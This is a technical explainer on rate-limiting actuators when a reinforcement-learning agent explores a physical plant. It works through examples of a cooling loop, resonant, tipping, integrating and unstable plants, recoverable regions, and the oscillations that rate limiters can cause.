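# Limiting how fast a reinforcement-learning controller may move its actuators while it explores a physical plant

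## Learning on a real machine, and the two ways to limit an actuator

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When the agent controls a physical machine, it tries out actions on real valves, motors or fans, and a bad action can overheat a room or damage a joint. One precaution is a rate limit, which bounds how fast the agent may move each actuator (the device through which it acts on the machine). The more familiar position limit bounds how far the actuator may move.

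*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the research cultures of the two fields. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, which allow millions of trials and often impose no safety constraints, while control engineering developed on physical equipment, where stability and safety come before optimal performance.

Some companies avoid the problem by letting the agent explore only in simulation. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical producer, built a simulator from plant data, trained an agent on it, and had operators review the agent's recommendations for six months before it took direct control of a distillation column. The agent has now run the column for more than four years, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with support from Yokogawa, the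 project's supplier. Many machines have no simulator that good. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues point out in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) that training and operation then happen on the same equipment, and the agent has to behave acceptably while it is still learning.

### The control loop and an example plant

The physical system under control is the plant. Sensors measure it, the policy (a rule, usually a neural network) turns the measurements into an action, and the actuator carries the action out. The plant responds, the sensors measure again, and the cycle repeats once per control step. In symbols, the plant's state $s_t$ at step $t$ and the action $a_t$ produce the next state,

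$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ stands for outside disturbances. The agent adjusts its policy so as to raise the total reward over time.

Control steps vary enormously in length. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used five-minute steps on the chiller plants of two sites, while Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, controlled a robot neck at 30 steps per second. At each step, the cooling agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 values, and its reward was the negative of the energy consumed during that step. Most of the values it chose were setpoints, which are targets for lower-level controllers, rather than actuator positions. Limiting how fast a setpoint changes does not directly limit how fast the equipment moves.

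A single cooling loop will serve as the example throughout. It has one valve, which admits chilled water, and one temperature $T$. If $u$ is the valve opening in percent and $T_0$ the temperature at which the loop settles with the valve shut, then

$$\tau \frac{dT}{dt} = T_0 - K u - T, \qquad \tau = 60 \text{ s}, \quad K = 0.5\ ^\circ\text{C per percent}.$$

If the valve stays still, the temperature settles at $T_0 - Ku$, so each extra percent of opening eventually lowers it by 0.5 °C. The time constant $\tau$ is one minute, so the temperature covers about 63% of the distance to its steady state in one minute and 95% in three. The valve can open anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the warmest and coldest steady states are 50 °C apart. Its rate limit is $R$ = 0.1% per second, so a full stroke takes at least 1,000 s, or nearly 17 minutes.

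Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, had an agent regulate temperature and airflow on a Google server floor through the fans and valves of many dozens of air handling units. Several units affected any given temperature, but a linear model was still accurate enough to control the floor, although it needed the last five 30-second steps of measurements and actions as input. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, likewise base their safety method on the typically smooth behaviour of systems such as data-centre cooling units.

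### What ordinary exploration does to an actuator

An agent that always takes the action it currently prefers never learns whether another would have been better, so it must explore. With continuous actions such as valve openings, the usual method is to add random noise to the policy's output:

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\mu(s_t)$ is the preferred action, and the algorithm draws $\varepsilon_t$ at every step from a bell curve of width $\sigma$. Each draw is independent of the others, so engineers call this white noise.

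Suppose the example valve has a control step of 10 s and noise with $\sigma$ = 10% of opening. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the valve typically jumps by about 14% at each step, in either direction. The temperature barely follows. Its standard deviation is about 1.4 °C, whereas a steady offset of 10% would shift it by 5 °C. The agent learns little from all this valve movement because successive disturbances cancel before the plant has time to respond. Raffin and colleagues list this cancellation among the drawbacks of white noise on real robots, along with shaking and wear.

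The start of training can be even rougher. Many algorithms begin by choosing actions uniformly at random over the whole range, as López and Cruz (2026) did in *Fade to...Red?* for the first 1,000 steps with their simulated robots. Two such actions differ by a third of the range on average, and occasionally by almost all of it, so a valve updated this way every ten seconds would move by an average of 33% of its range each time.

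Raffin and colleagues used a continuity cost to measure how rough exploration is during training. The cost is 100 times the mean squared increment (the change in an action from one control step to the next), with each increment expressed as a fraction of the largest possible one. It ranges from 0 for a constant action to 100 for an actuator that jumps from one limit to the other at every step. On four simulated locomotion tasks, a standard algorithm with white noise scored between 3.6 and 5.1. Because the cost squares the increments, these scores correspond to a typical jump of 19 to 23% of the range at every step. Without any noise, the same algorithm still scored 1.8 to 2.6, or jumps of 13 to 16%, so noise causes only part of the roughness, at least in robots that have to run. An untrained policy can also be a hazard. The *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle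 Inverted Pendulum* (2024) identifies the random starting policy, alongside the noise, as the source of risk in real experiments.

Other kinds of noise are gentler. López and Cruz drove a simulated arm with noise alone. Slowly drifting noise reduced jerk, measured as the squared change in the increment, 19-fold compared with white noise. It also moved the gripper farther from its starting point, to an average maximum distance of 61 cm, compared with 25 cm for white noise. These figures describe commands to a simulated arm and do not measure wear.

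Raffin and colleagues observed tendon damage directly when they tried white noise on their robot neck, which four tendons pull into position. They had to stop early because the rapid commands would have broken the tendons. Their setup already had both kinds of limit. The agent could change each tendon's force by at most 5 N per step, and the force had to stay between 10 and 40 N. But at 30 steps per second the force could cross that whole range in a fifth of a second, so the rate limit was far too loose to protect the tendons.

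### Position limits and rate limits

A position limit $U$ bounds the value of the action. For the valve,

$$0 \le u_t \le U, \qquad U = 100\%,$$

and for an actuator that moves both ways from a centre, such as an aircraft's control surface, $|u_t| \le U$. A rate limit bounds the increment:

$$|u_t - u_{t-1}| \le \Delta, \qquad \Delta = R\,h,$$

where $h$ is the length of a control step. The per-step limit $\Delta$ means nothing without $h$. With $R$ = 0.1% per second, $\Delta$ is 1% for a step of 10 s and 3% for a step of 30 s. Engineers also speak of a slew-rate limit or a velocity limit, and they mean the same thing.

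The following sequences of valve settings, 10 s apart, show how the two limits differ.

| Valve settings (%) | Position limit, 0 to 100% | Rate limit, 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50.8, 50.1, 51 | allows | allows |
| 0, 100, 0, 100 | allows | forbids |
| 50, 52, 54, 56 | allows | forbids |
| 99, 100, 101, 102 | forbids | allows |
| 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 100 | allows | allows |

The last row matters most for anyone who relies on a rate limit, because a policy under such a limit can still reach every setting. It can move the valve from shut to fully open in a hundred permitted steps and take the temperature through all 50 °C on the way. A rate limit alone therefore cannot keep the plant within a range. A position limit can hold the example loop within 2 °C of a given operating temperature by confining the valve to within 4% of the matching opening, provided that the heat load stays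 constant. However, the agent then never learns anything about the other openings. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the general form of this remedy, a set of actions so narrow that every one of them is safe, and calls it usually very restrictive.

A large part of both limits' appeal is that they apply to actions. Luo and colleagues separate constraints on actions, which a policy can be certain to satisfy, from constraints on measurements such as temperatures, which depend on a prediction of how the plant will respond. The inverted pendulum in the *Technical Report* shuts itself down when it violates a "positional limit", which can sound like a limit on actions, but the position is a measured state of the plant that the policy cannot set directly.

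### What "unstable" can mean

Writers on learning controllers use "unstable" for several different events, so a claim that a limit prevents instability is hard to judge without knowing which event it refers to.

In control theory, instability mainly means runaway, where the plant leaves its operating point and keeps moving away from it. Vernade and colleagues call a target state stable if a plant started near it remains near it, and asymptotically stable if the plant also converges to it. *Optimization of fluid mixing by reinforcement learning using limit cycles* (2026) gives an example of runaway in which the policy sets the torque on a vessel as a weighted sum of its present and previous angular velocities. For some weights the velocity diverges, the reward diverges with it, and learning stops. The example cooling loop cannot run away like this under any policy, because the position limit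 alone, which keeps the valve between 0 and 100%, confines the temperature to a band of 50 °C.

A bad policy can make the cooling loop oscillate. If the policy opens the valve fully whenever the temperature is above target and shuts it whenever the temperature is below, the temperature enters a limit cycle, swinging back and forth without the swings growing or dying out. Rate limits can also cause oscillation. *How do you handle manual operations*, a piece of advice for process engineers, warns of a burst of oscillations when a controller's output changes faster than its valve can follow.

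Process engineers often worry about a temperature or concentration leaving its safe range. This can happen even in a loop that is stable by the theoretical definition, for instance if it overshoots for a minute and then settles exactly on target. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes whether safety must hold at every step or only on average, and whether it must hold during training or only once the policy is finished. Process plants typically need safety at every step, both during and after training, and standard algorithms do not offer that. Vernade and colleagues note that the objective of these algorithms leaves out behaviour during learning, and that the agent may violate safety requirements on the way to a good policy even when the designer writes them into the reward.

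Finally, "unstable" may describe the learning algorithm. Many agents contain a second network, the critic, which estimates the long-term reward of each action, and its estimates can diverge. Vernade and colleagues observe that widely used algorithms have no guarantee against this. A rate limit does not fix the problem, which arises in the agent's calculations, but it does limit how fast the resulting policy can move the valve.

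### Why engineers limit the rate

Engineers most often say they limit how fast actuators move to spare the hardware, a reason much older than learning controllers. NI's *Control Output Rate Limiting*, a help page for conventional control software, cites unnecessary actuator wear and sudden large power demands. Lazic and colleagues limited the change in fan speed and valve opening per step because large changes may degrade hardware over time. They report no measurements of wear, so this is sound engineering habit more than a finding. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), which describes a residential heating and cooling trial, suggests penalising fast changes in future work to prevent rapid cycling and make actuators last longer.

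In robotics, the limit on how fast an actuator can move is often a property of the machine. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) attributes it to motor inertia, the bandwidth of the power amplifier and the stiffness of the transmission. If a policy's command exceeds the limit, the hardware may silently discard the command, trip its overcurrent protection or suffer permanent joint damage. The engineer can only choose whether the software keeps commands within the limit before sending them.

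A second reason is that a valve that moves slowly compared with the plant's response keeps the temperature close to the steady state for the current opening. Control theory has theorems that make this precise for stable plants. In the example loop, a valve moving steadily at 0.1% per second keeps the temperature within $KR\tau$ = 3 °C of that steady state, while a sudden full stroke immediately puts it 50 °C away.

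The third reason is time to intervene, which is supported more by arithmetic and by how companies run these plants than by any experiment. Luo and colleagues' agent worked through a building management system that could switch back to its conventional controller. ENEOS kept its alarms and automatic interlocks active, and its operators could stop the agent. RLCore's *Safety Guardrails*, a vendor's product page, lists limits on the change per step alongside alarms for operators. These safeguards work only if a problem develops more slowly than the response to it.

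Suppose a faulty policy drives the example valve from half open to shut. With no rate limit, the temperature is 15.8 °C too high after one minute and 24.8 °C too high after five. With the limit, it is 1.1 °C too high after one minute and 12 °C after five. The limit therefore helps a great deal if an automatic alarm acts within a minute, but not if the plant relies on an operator who checks every 15 minutes, which is about how often the ENEOS operators used to adjust their valves. After 15 minutes, the valve has been shut for over six minutes and the temperature has risen by the full 25 °C. The limit can also slow recovery if it applies to the fallback controller, the trusted conventional controller that takes over from the agent. A valve that has been closing for five minutes then needs another five to return to its starting position.

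## Which plants a rate limit can protect

The 3 °C bound on the example loop's distance from its steady state is a special case of a general result about plants with slowly varying inputs. The result covers many stable plants, including nonlinear ones, and holds whatever the policy does. It fails for plants that drift, have a runaway region, or need constant feedback to stay at their operating point. A rate limit can do harm on plants of the last kind.

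### Slow inputs and stable plants

Kelemen published the basic theorem in 1986. Lawrence and Rugh proved it again under a weaker condition on the input and showed that the proof can sometimes yield explicit bounds (*On a stability theorem for nonlinear systems with slowly varying inputs*, 1990). Khalil and Kokotovic derived it by treating the plant and its input as processes on two different time scales (*On stability properties of nonlinear systems with slowly varying inputs*, 1991). Liberzon and Shim describe results of this type as now standard textbook material (*Stability of nonlinear systems with slow and fast time variation and switching*).

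Write the plant as $dx/dt = f(x, u)$, with state $x$ and input $u$. Choi, Shim and Seo (2005), in *On a Stability Property of Nonlinear Systems with Periodic Inputs*, set out the assumptions:

- The function $f$ is continuously differentiable, and the input stays within a bounded range that has no gaps.
- Every constant input $u$ along the way has a steady state $x^*(u)$, so that $f(x^*(u), u) = 0$.
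- Each of these steady states is exponentially stable, which means that small disturbances die out at least as fast as a decaying exponential.
- The plant starts close to the steady state for its initial input.

If the input then changes slowly enough, the state stays close to $x^*(u(t))$, the steady state for the current input. Sultan's *Simple Conditions for Arbitrarily Close Deployment and Equilibrium Paths and Quasistationary Deployment* restates the version in Khalil's textbook, which also bounds the distance between the state and this steady state. The bound is proportional to the limit on the input's rate, so halving the rate limit halves the bound. This version requires a single decay rate that works at every setting.

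Exponential stability affects how much a slower input reduces the gap between the plant's state and its steady state. Sultan gives the example $dx/dt = -(x-u)^3$, which always settles at $x = u$ but ever more slowly as it gets close. If $u$ rises at a steady rate $R$, the state ends up trailing it by $R^{1/3}$, so making the input a thousand times slower reduces the gap only tenfold. Choi and colleagues note that Khalil and Kokotovic's version of the theorem covers plants like this one, provided that the region from which the plant returns to its steady state does not shrink to nothing anywhere along the way.

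A digital controller measures and acts only at intervals. Lawrence (2000) proved a matching theorem for that case in *A stability property of nonlinear sampled-data systems with slowly varying inputs*.

### The bound for the cooling loop

For the example loop the bound takes two lines. Let $e = T - (T_0 - Ku)$ be the gap between the temperature and the steady state for the current valve opening. Differentiating it and substituting the loop's equation gives

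$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\frac{e}{\tau} + K\frac{du}{dt}.$$

The loop's own dynamics close the gap at a speed of $e/\tau$, while the moving valve can open it at a speed of at most $KR$, or 0.05 °C per second. The two speeds balance at $e = KR\tau$, which is 0.5 × 0.1 × 60 = 3 °C. Including the start,

$$|e(t)| \le |e(0)|\,e^{-t/\tau} + KR\tau\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right).$$

If the loop starts 10 °C away from its steady state, only 0.5 °C of that is left after three minutes.

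The formula assumes that the valve moves continuously. A valve that jumps by $\Delta$ at each control step produces a slightly larger gap, up to $K\Delta/(1 - e^{-h/\tau})$ just after a jump. This maximum is 3.3 °C with jumps of 1% every 10 s and 3.8 °C with jumps of 3% every 30 s, although $R$ is the same in both cases. The formula also assumes a constant heat load. If the load changes so that $T_0$ drifts by 0.01 °C per second, the bound grows by 0.6 °C. A sudden change in load has the same effect as a new start.

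Davydov, Centorrino and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Varying Convex Optimization*, prove a bound of the same form for a much wider class of systems. Their condition is contraction: under the same input, any two trajectories must approach each other at some minimum rate $c$, wherever they start. If $\ell$ measures how strongly a change in the input changes $dx/dt$, the distance from the moving steady state is eventually at most

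$$\frac{\ell}{c^2} \times \text{(the fastest rate of change of the input)}.$$

The cooling loop has $c = 1/\tau$ and $\ell = K/\tau$, which gives $KR\tau$ again. Contraction is a stronger assumption than a stable steady state at every setting, but it means the plant no longer has to start near its steady state. The formula also gives a number, whereas the classical theorems often guarantee only that some sufficiently slow rate exists. Sultan's *Close tracking of equilibrium paths* also derives relations for calculating a distance given a permitted rate, and a rate given a permitted distance.

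### Why the bound covers a bad policy

These theorems treat the input as an external signal, but their bounds also hold when a policy chooses the input in response to measurements, provided a rate limiter sits between the policy and the valve. Badly designed feedback can destabilise a stable plant, but any policy produces some sequence of valve positions, and the limiter keeps that sequence within the limit. A bound that holds for every signal within the limit therefore holds for an untrained network, for random noise and for a policy that opens the valve when it should close it. The derivation for the cooling loop used only the size of $du/dt$.

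The argument works only if the theorem covers every signal within the limit. Khalil's version covers every smooth input whose rate stays within the bound, as Sultan points out. Sultan's own theorem shows only that, for any desired closeness, *some* staircase of inputs moves the plant from one steady state to another. That helps an engineer who plans the staircase, but it doesn't protect the plant when an agent picks a different one.

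Liberzon and Shim treat arbitrary inputs with jumps. They add up the input's movement, including jumps, and require its long-run average to stay below a threshold. However, they assume that the plant has the same steady state for every input, which is not true when the input is a valve that changes the temperature. The staircase formula above applies to the cooling loop without this assumption, because it follows directly from the loop's equation.

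Even when the bound holds, the temperature may not converge, because a bad policy can make the valve and the temperature swing back and forth indefinitely.

When the agent chooses setpoints, as in Luo and colleagues' cooling system, the setpoint is the input and the plant includes the lower-level controllers. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) extends the contraction bound to such arrangements. It covers a plant running under its own controller and state estimator while a parameter of the loop varies. One application is a controller that follows a moving reference. The equipment can be unstable by itself, as long as the inner loop as a whole contracts.

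A stable plant can stay near its steady state even when its input moves quickly. Choi and colleagues proved this for a fast periodic oscillation added to a slowly varying input, as in pulse-width modulation, where a controller switches a device on and off rapidly to obtain an intermediate effect. In the cooling loop, an oscillation with a period much shorter than one minute averages out. A rate limit would suppress this oscillation, which might reduce wear on the valve but would do little to keep the temperature steady.

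### What the rate limit adds to a position limit

A position limit alone keeps the state of any stable linear plant bounded, as it does for the cooling loop. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) likewise notes that if an aircraft is stable by itself, a bounded control input keeps its state bounded from any starting point. But the bound can be uncomfortably large, and a rate limit helps in that case.

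The clearest case is a plant that rings, such as a load hanging from a crane or a flexible robot arm. Take

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + 0.1\,\frac{dx}{dt} + x = u, \qquad |u| \le 1.$$

A constant input of 1 eventually gives $x = 1$. The plant resonates at 1 radian per second (about one swing every 6.3 s) with a damping ratio of 0.05, so each free swing is 73% as large as the one before. At that frequency, it multiplies the amplitude of a sinusoidal input by $1/(2 \times 0.05) = 10$. A sinusoid of amplitude 1 stays within the position limit but makes the plant swing between −10 and 10. A policy that mistakenly pushes in the direction the load is already moving would generate such a signal by itself.

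If the input's slope is limited to 0.1 per second, a sinusoid at 1 radian per second can have an amplitude $A$ of at most 0.1, because its maximum slope is also $A$. The plant then swings only between −1 and 1. Without the rate limit, a square wave that jumps between the position limits in time with the resonance drives the plant to about 12.7, somewhat farther than a sinusoid can. Under the rate limit, the worst signal is a triangle wave, which takes the plant about 1.3 away from the steady state for the current input.

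A rate limit caps the amplitude of a sinusoid of frequency $\omega$ at $R/\omega$, so it weakens fast signals and does not affect slow ones. The limit $R$ must be smaller than $U\omega$ to reduce the resonant response. In the example, a limit of 1 per second would let the full sinusoid through, and the plant would still reach 10. The cooling loop has no resonance, so a rate limit does not reduce the largest temperature excursion that a bad policy could eventually cause.

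### Stable at every setting, but only if moved slowly

Some nonlinear plants settle to a steady state at every constant input but still run away if the input changes too fast. This is called rate-induced tipping. *Hopf bifurcations in fast/slow systems with rate-dependent tipping* (2016) explains that the steady state remains stable as the input changes, but above a critical rate it moves faster than the plant can follow.

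*Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert* (2022) works with a simple example,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x + y)^2 - 1,$$

where $y$ is the input. With $y$ held still, the plant has a stable steady state at $x = -1 - y$ and an unstable one at $x = 1 - y$. If $x$ rises above the unstable one, it runs off to infinity. To see the effect of speed, let $z = x + y$ and suppose that $y$ rises at a steady rate $v$. Then

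$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z^2 - 1 + v.$$

For $v$ below 1, $z$ can settle at $-\sqrt{1 - v}$, and the plant follows its steady state at a fixed distance. For $v$ above 1, the right-hand side is always positive, so $z$ keeps growing and the plant runs away if the ramp lasts long enough. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) describes the same change for steady ramps in general. Below the critical rate, every trajectory that starts near the moving steady state follows it, and above that rate no trajectory does.

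A rate limit is the right protection here, but the right value is hard to find. The critical rate depends on how far the input moves and in what pattern. If $y$ rises by a total of 3 along the smooth S-shaped curve used in the 2022 paper, the plant does not run away until the curve's steepest slope reaches 3. If $y$ rises by the same amount in a straight line, the plant runs away at a slope of about 2.2. An engineer who tested only the smooth curve would set the limit too high. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) states that a critical rate can be hard or even impossible to estimate, and that explicit formulas exist only for special classes of problems.

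Tipping can also be temporary. *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015) describes plants that leave their steady state when the input moves too fast, visit another state, and later return. This still counts as failure if the plant is unsafe before it returns, for example if a reactor spends an hour at a dangerous temperature. Plants that contract everywhere, such as the cooling loop, cannot tip either temporarily or permanently.

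### Drifting plants and plants with a runaway region

A tank with a pump drawing liquid out at a fixed rate has no steady state for most valve settings. If the inflow exceeds the outflow, the level rises until the tank overflows. Engineers call such a plant integrating, because the level accumulates every past difference between inflow and outflow. The slow-input theorems do not apply to it, and a rate limit cannot keep the level within bounds.

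Suppose the tank is half full and the valve is at 50%, where inflow matches outflow. Each percent of opening above that raises the level by 0.01% of the tank's height per second. If a faulty policy opens the valve fully at once, the tank overflows after 100 s. The limit of 0.1% per second delays the overflow to 316 s but does not prevent it.

A plant that oscillates with no damping has the same weakness. If the plant in the resonance example had no damping, the permitted sinusoid of amplitude 0.1 would make the plant's swings grow by 0.05 per second, without end.

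*Global stabilization of linear systems with bounds on the feedback* (Laporte, Chaillet and Chitour, 2016) shows how to build a controller that returns a linear plant to its target from any starting point while respecting any chosen position and rate limits. The construction works for plants that feedback can stabilise in the absence of limits, as long as no part of the plant grows exponentially by itself. Clipping the output of an ordinary linear controller does not always work. According to the review that opens *Global stabilization of classes of linear control systems* (Laporte, Chaillet and Chitour, 2015), a clipped linear controller fails to stabilise chains of three or more integrators from some starting points. For an undamped oscillator, a clipped controller's output changes faster as the swings get larger, so it exceeds any rate limit if the plant starts far enough from its target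 (Laporte, Chaillet and Chitour, 2016).

These results show only that some controller can recover the plant. Someone who lets an agent explore needs to know whether the plant is safe under every policy. The cooling loop's 3 °C bound does hold under every policy, but the tank's safety depends on the policy or on an interlock that shuts the valve when the level is high.

A chemical reactor that produces its own heat is more treacherous, because it looks stable over part of the valve's range. In a common simplified model, heat production grows exponentially with temperature while cooling grows only in proportion to it. In scaled units,

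$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = e^{\theta} - c\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the temperature rise and $c$ the strength of the cooling. At $c = 5$ the reactor settles at $\theta = 0.26$, and at $c = 3$ it settles at 0.62. Below $c = 2.72$ it has no steady state, and the temperature climbs until the reactants run out. However slowly an agent reduces the cooling, the reactor runs away once $c$ has stayed below 2.72 for long enough. *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems*, a set of lecture notes, states the condition that fails here: the state stays near the steady state only as long as that steady state attracts it.

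A position limit that keeps the agent from reducing the cooling below $c = 3$ solves the problem. The reactor in this model then stays safe even when the cooling drops from 5 to 3 instantly, so the rate limit adds no safety in that range.

### Unstable plants

An unstable plant, such as an inverted pendulum or many modern fighter aircraft, diverges from its operating point unless feedback continually corrects it. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* states that when actuators have position and rate limits, an unstable plant always has some starting states from which no controller can keep it from diverging.

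Stoorvogel, Saberi and Shi (2004), in *Properties of recoverable region and semi-global stabilization in recoverable region*, define the recoverable region as the set of starting states from which some permitted input can bring the plant back. The simplest unstable plant shows how a rate limit shrinks it. Let

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a x + b u, \qquad |u| \le U, \qquad \left|\frac{du}{dt}\right| \le R,$$

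where $a$ and $b$ are positive and $a$ is the rate at which a deviation grows by itself. Solving the equation gives

$$x(t)\,e^{-at} = x(0) + b\int_0^t e^{-as}\,u(s)\,ds.$$

Suppose that $x(0)$ is positive and the actuator starts at $u = 0$. To bring $x$ back, the integral term has to cancel $x(0)$. The best the controller can do is to drive $u$ down at the full rate $R$ until it reaches $-U$ after $U/R$ seconds, and then hold it there. Even if it does this forever, the integral term contributes no more than

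$$b\int_0^\infty e^{-as}\min(Rs, U)\,ds = \frac{bR}{a^2}\left(1 - e^{-aU/R}\right).$$

Recovery is therefore possible only if $|x(0)|$ is below this value. The factor $e^{-as}$ shows why speed matters so much. The deviation keeps growing, so a later correction does less to offset it. The formula becomes $bU/a$ with no rate limit and approaches $bR/a^2$ with a very tight one, where a stronger actuator no longer helps.

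In the table, $a = b = U = 1$ and time is in seconds. The last two columns assume that the plant starts at $x = 0$ and $u = 0$, and that a faulty policy drives the actuator in one direction as fast as the rate limit allows. Both columns give the time by which the fallback controller must take over. The first assumes that the fallback is under the same rate limit, and the second that it can move the actuator instantly.

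| Rate limit $R$ | Largest recoverable deviation | Deadline, limited fallback | Deadline, unlimited fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0.69 s | 0.69 s |
| 1 per second | 0.63 | 0.59 s | 1.15 s |
| 0.1 per second | 0.10 | 0.69 s | 2.61 s |

If the rate limit also applies to the fallback controller, it gives no extra time for recovery, because it slows the correction as much as the fault. It also makes the plant far more vulnerable to disturbances, since one of 0.1 is then enough to cause a loss of control. The limit helps only if it applies to the agent alone and the actuator itself is fast.

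The actuator's position also matters. With $R = 1$, suppose that $x$ is zero but a faulty policy has already pushed the actuator to $u = 1$. Reversing it takes two seconds, and by then the deviation has grown too large to recover. An alarm that monitors only $x$ would not have gone off. A rate limiter also adds phase lag to the feedback that an unstable plant depends on, which contributed to the crashes of the Gripen fighter.

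Fusion researchers measure such a region on real machines. A tokamak confines hot plasma in a ring with magnetic fields, and in many designs the plasma drifts up or down at an accelerating speed unless coils push it back. *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak* (2024) computes the largest displacement from which the plasma can recover, which depends on how fast the instability grows, the controller's delay, and the power supply's maximum voltage, current and slew rate. *Maximum Controllable Displacement* reports an experiment on the NSTX tokamak in which operators switched the vertical control off, let the plasma drift a set distance, and switched the control back on to see whether the plasma recovered. According to *ITER Vertical Stability Guidance from Multi-machine Experiments*, the recoverable displacement must exceed 4% of the plasma's minor radius for robust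 operation. *Yinsen* (2026), a design study for a compact tokamak, simulates control after a displacement of 10 cm with a supply whose current can change by at most 2,500 amperes per millisecond. These studies show that designers count slew rate among the limits on recovery, but they do not separate its effect from that of the other limits.

No controller can recover a plant from outside the region, and an ordinary controller may not be able to use all of it. In *Antiwindup and Override Control for Exponentially Unstable Systems with Actuator Constraints*, Glattfelder and Schaufelberger (2005) simulated an inverted pendulum on a slider whose actuator had both position and slew limits. In scaled units, the actuator could exert a force between −1 and 1. With a standard controller, the pendulum survived sudden loads of up to 0.575 and steps in target speed of up to about 0.73. Removing the controller's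 anti-windup, which stops its internal sum of errors from building up while the actuator is at its limit, lowered the largest speed step only to about 0.72. A redesigned controller recovered performance lost to clipping by keeping the stabilising feedback active near the limits. It survived loads of up to 0.90 and a speed step of 2.

For larger plants, the recoverable region is harder to compute. Stoorvogel and colleagues cite LeMay's 1964 result that, with only a position limit, the unstable part of a linear plant alone determines whether recovery is possible, so the stable part can start anywhere. A rate limit complicates this because the actuator's position becomes part of the plant's state, and the position limit becomes a limit on that state. Stoorvogel and colleagues also handle limits on the state and reduce the size of the calculation, but the computation required still grows steeply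 with the number of remaining variables.

### Classifying a plant

Before relying on a rate limit, an engineer can classify the plant by running a few tests, first in simulation and then on the equipment with a trusted controller ready to take over.

1. Establish what the agent's action moves. If it is a setpoint, the lower-level controllers belong to the plant and should keep running during the tests.
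2. Hold the actuators still at several settings across the permitted range, including both ends, and under the lightest and heaviest loads. Wait several time constants each time, and stop as soon as a measurement nears its safe limit.
3. Nudge the plant and watch for ringing. If each swing is a fraction $q$ of the one before, a lightly damped plant amplifies a sinusoid at its resonance by roughly $\pi/\ln(1/q)$. A ratio of 0.73 gives the factor of 10 in the example above.
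4. Approach each setting from above and from below. Different final values mean that the plant has more than one steady state there, so it may tip.
5. In simulation, move the actuators across their whole range in a straight line at the full permitted rate, in both directions, and also reverse them in time with any resonance.

| Behaviour with the actuators held still | What a rate limit does | What else the plant needs |
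|---|---|---|
| Settles smoothly at every setting | Keeps the plant within a known distance of its moving steady state | A position limit, if some steady states are unsafe |
| Settles after many swings | Reduces resonance if $R$ is well below $U\omega$ | A position limit, and a check of the worst signal |
| Settles, but at one of several values | Prevents rate-induced tipping below a critical rate | Simulated ramps at full speed, with a wide margin |
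| Settles at some settings and runs away at others | Delays the runaway | A position limit that excludes the dangerous settings |
| Drifts at a steady speed | Delays the moment when it leaves its safe range | An interlock or a trusted controller on the drifting quantity |
| Accelerates away | Shrinks the recoverable region if it also binds the fallback controller | A stabilising controller that always runs, with the agent adjusting only its setpoints |

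## How a rate limiter can make a control loop oscillate

A controller moves the actuator to reduce the error. If a rate limiter slows the actuator down, the correction may continue after the error has changed sign and push the plant further from its target. The delay grows with the size of the movement, so the same loop can settle quickly after a small disturbance but oscillate after a large one. Engineers learned much about this problem from fighter aircraft, including some that crashed.

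### From a sine wave to a late triangle wave

Suppose a policy requests valve openings that swing sinusoidally about a mean, with amplitude $A$ and angular frequency $\omega$ ($2\pi$ divided by the period). The steepest slope of this request is $\omega A$. If the rate limit $R$ is at least that large, the valve follows exactly. If $R$ is much smaller, the following happens in each cycle:

1. The request rises faster than the valve can open, so the valve falls behind while moving at its full speed $R$.
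2. The request peaks and starts to fall. The valve is still below it, so the limiter keeps opening the valve.
3. The falling request meets the rising valve, and only then does the valve reverse.
4. The request drops away faster than the valve can close, and the same thing happens at the bottom of the swing.

The valve therefore traces a triangle wave with slopes of $\pm R$. Each side takes half a period, $\pi/\omega$, so the wave has an amplitude of $\pi R/(2\omega)$. The valve peaks when the request falls to this value, so its phase lag behind the request is $\arccos\left(\frac{\pi R}{2\omega A}\right)$.

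To work out what the limiter does to a feedback loop, engineers replace the triangle with its main sinusoidal component, whose amplitude is $8/\pi^2$ times that of the triangle. The resulting gain and lag form the limiter's describing function:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{4R}{\pi\omega A}, \qquad \text{lag} = \arccos\left(\frac{\pi R}{2\omega A}\right).$$

Marino and Sodja (2026), in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*, show that these formulas hold when the limiter saturates fully, which happens when $R/(\omega A)$ is below 0.537. At that point the request is at least 1.86 times as steep as the limit allows. For gentler requests, the valve follows part of the sine and moves at its rate limit for the rest, and they give longer formulas for that case. The table combines both sets of formulas.

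| Steepest slope of the request, relative to $R$ | Gain | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1.00 | 0° |
| 1.25 | 0.95 | 6° |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 16° |
| 2 | 0.64 | 38° |
| 3 | 0.42 | 58° |
| 5 | 0.25 | 72° |
| 10 | 0.13 | 81° |

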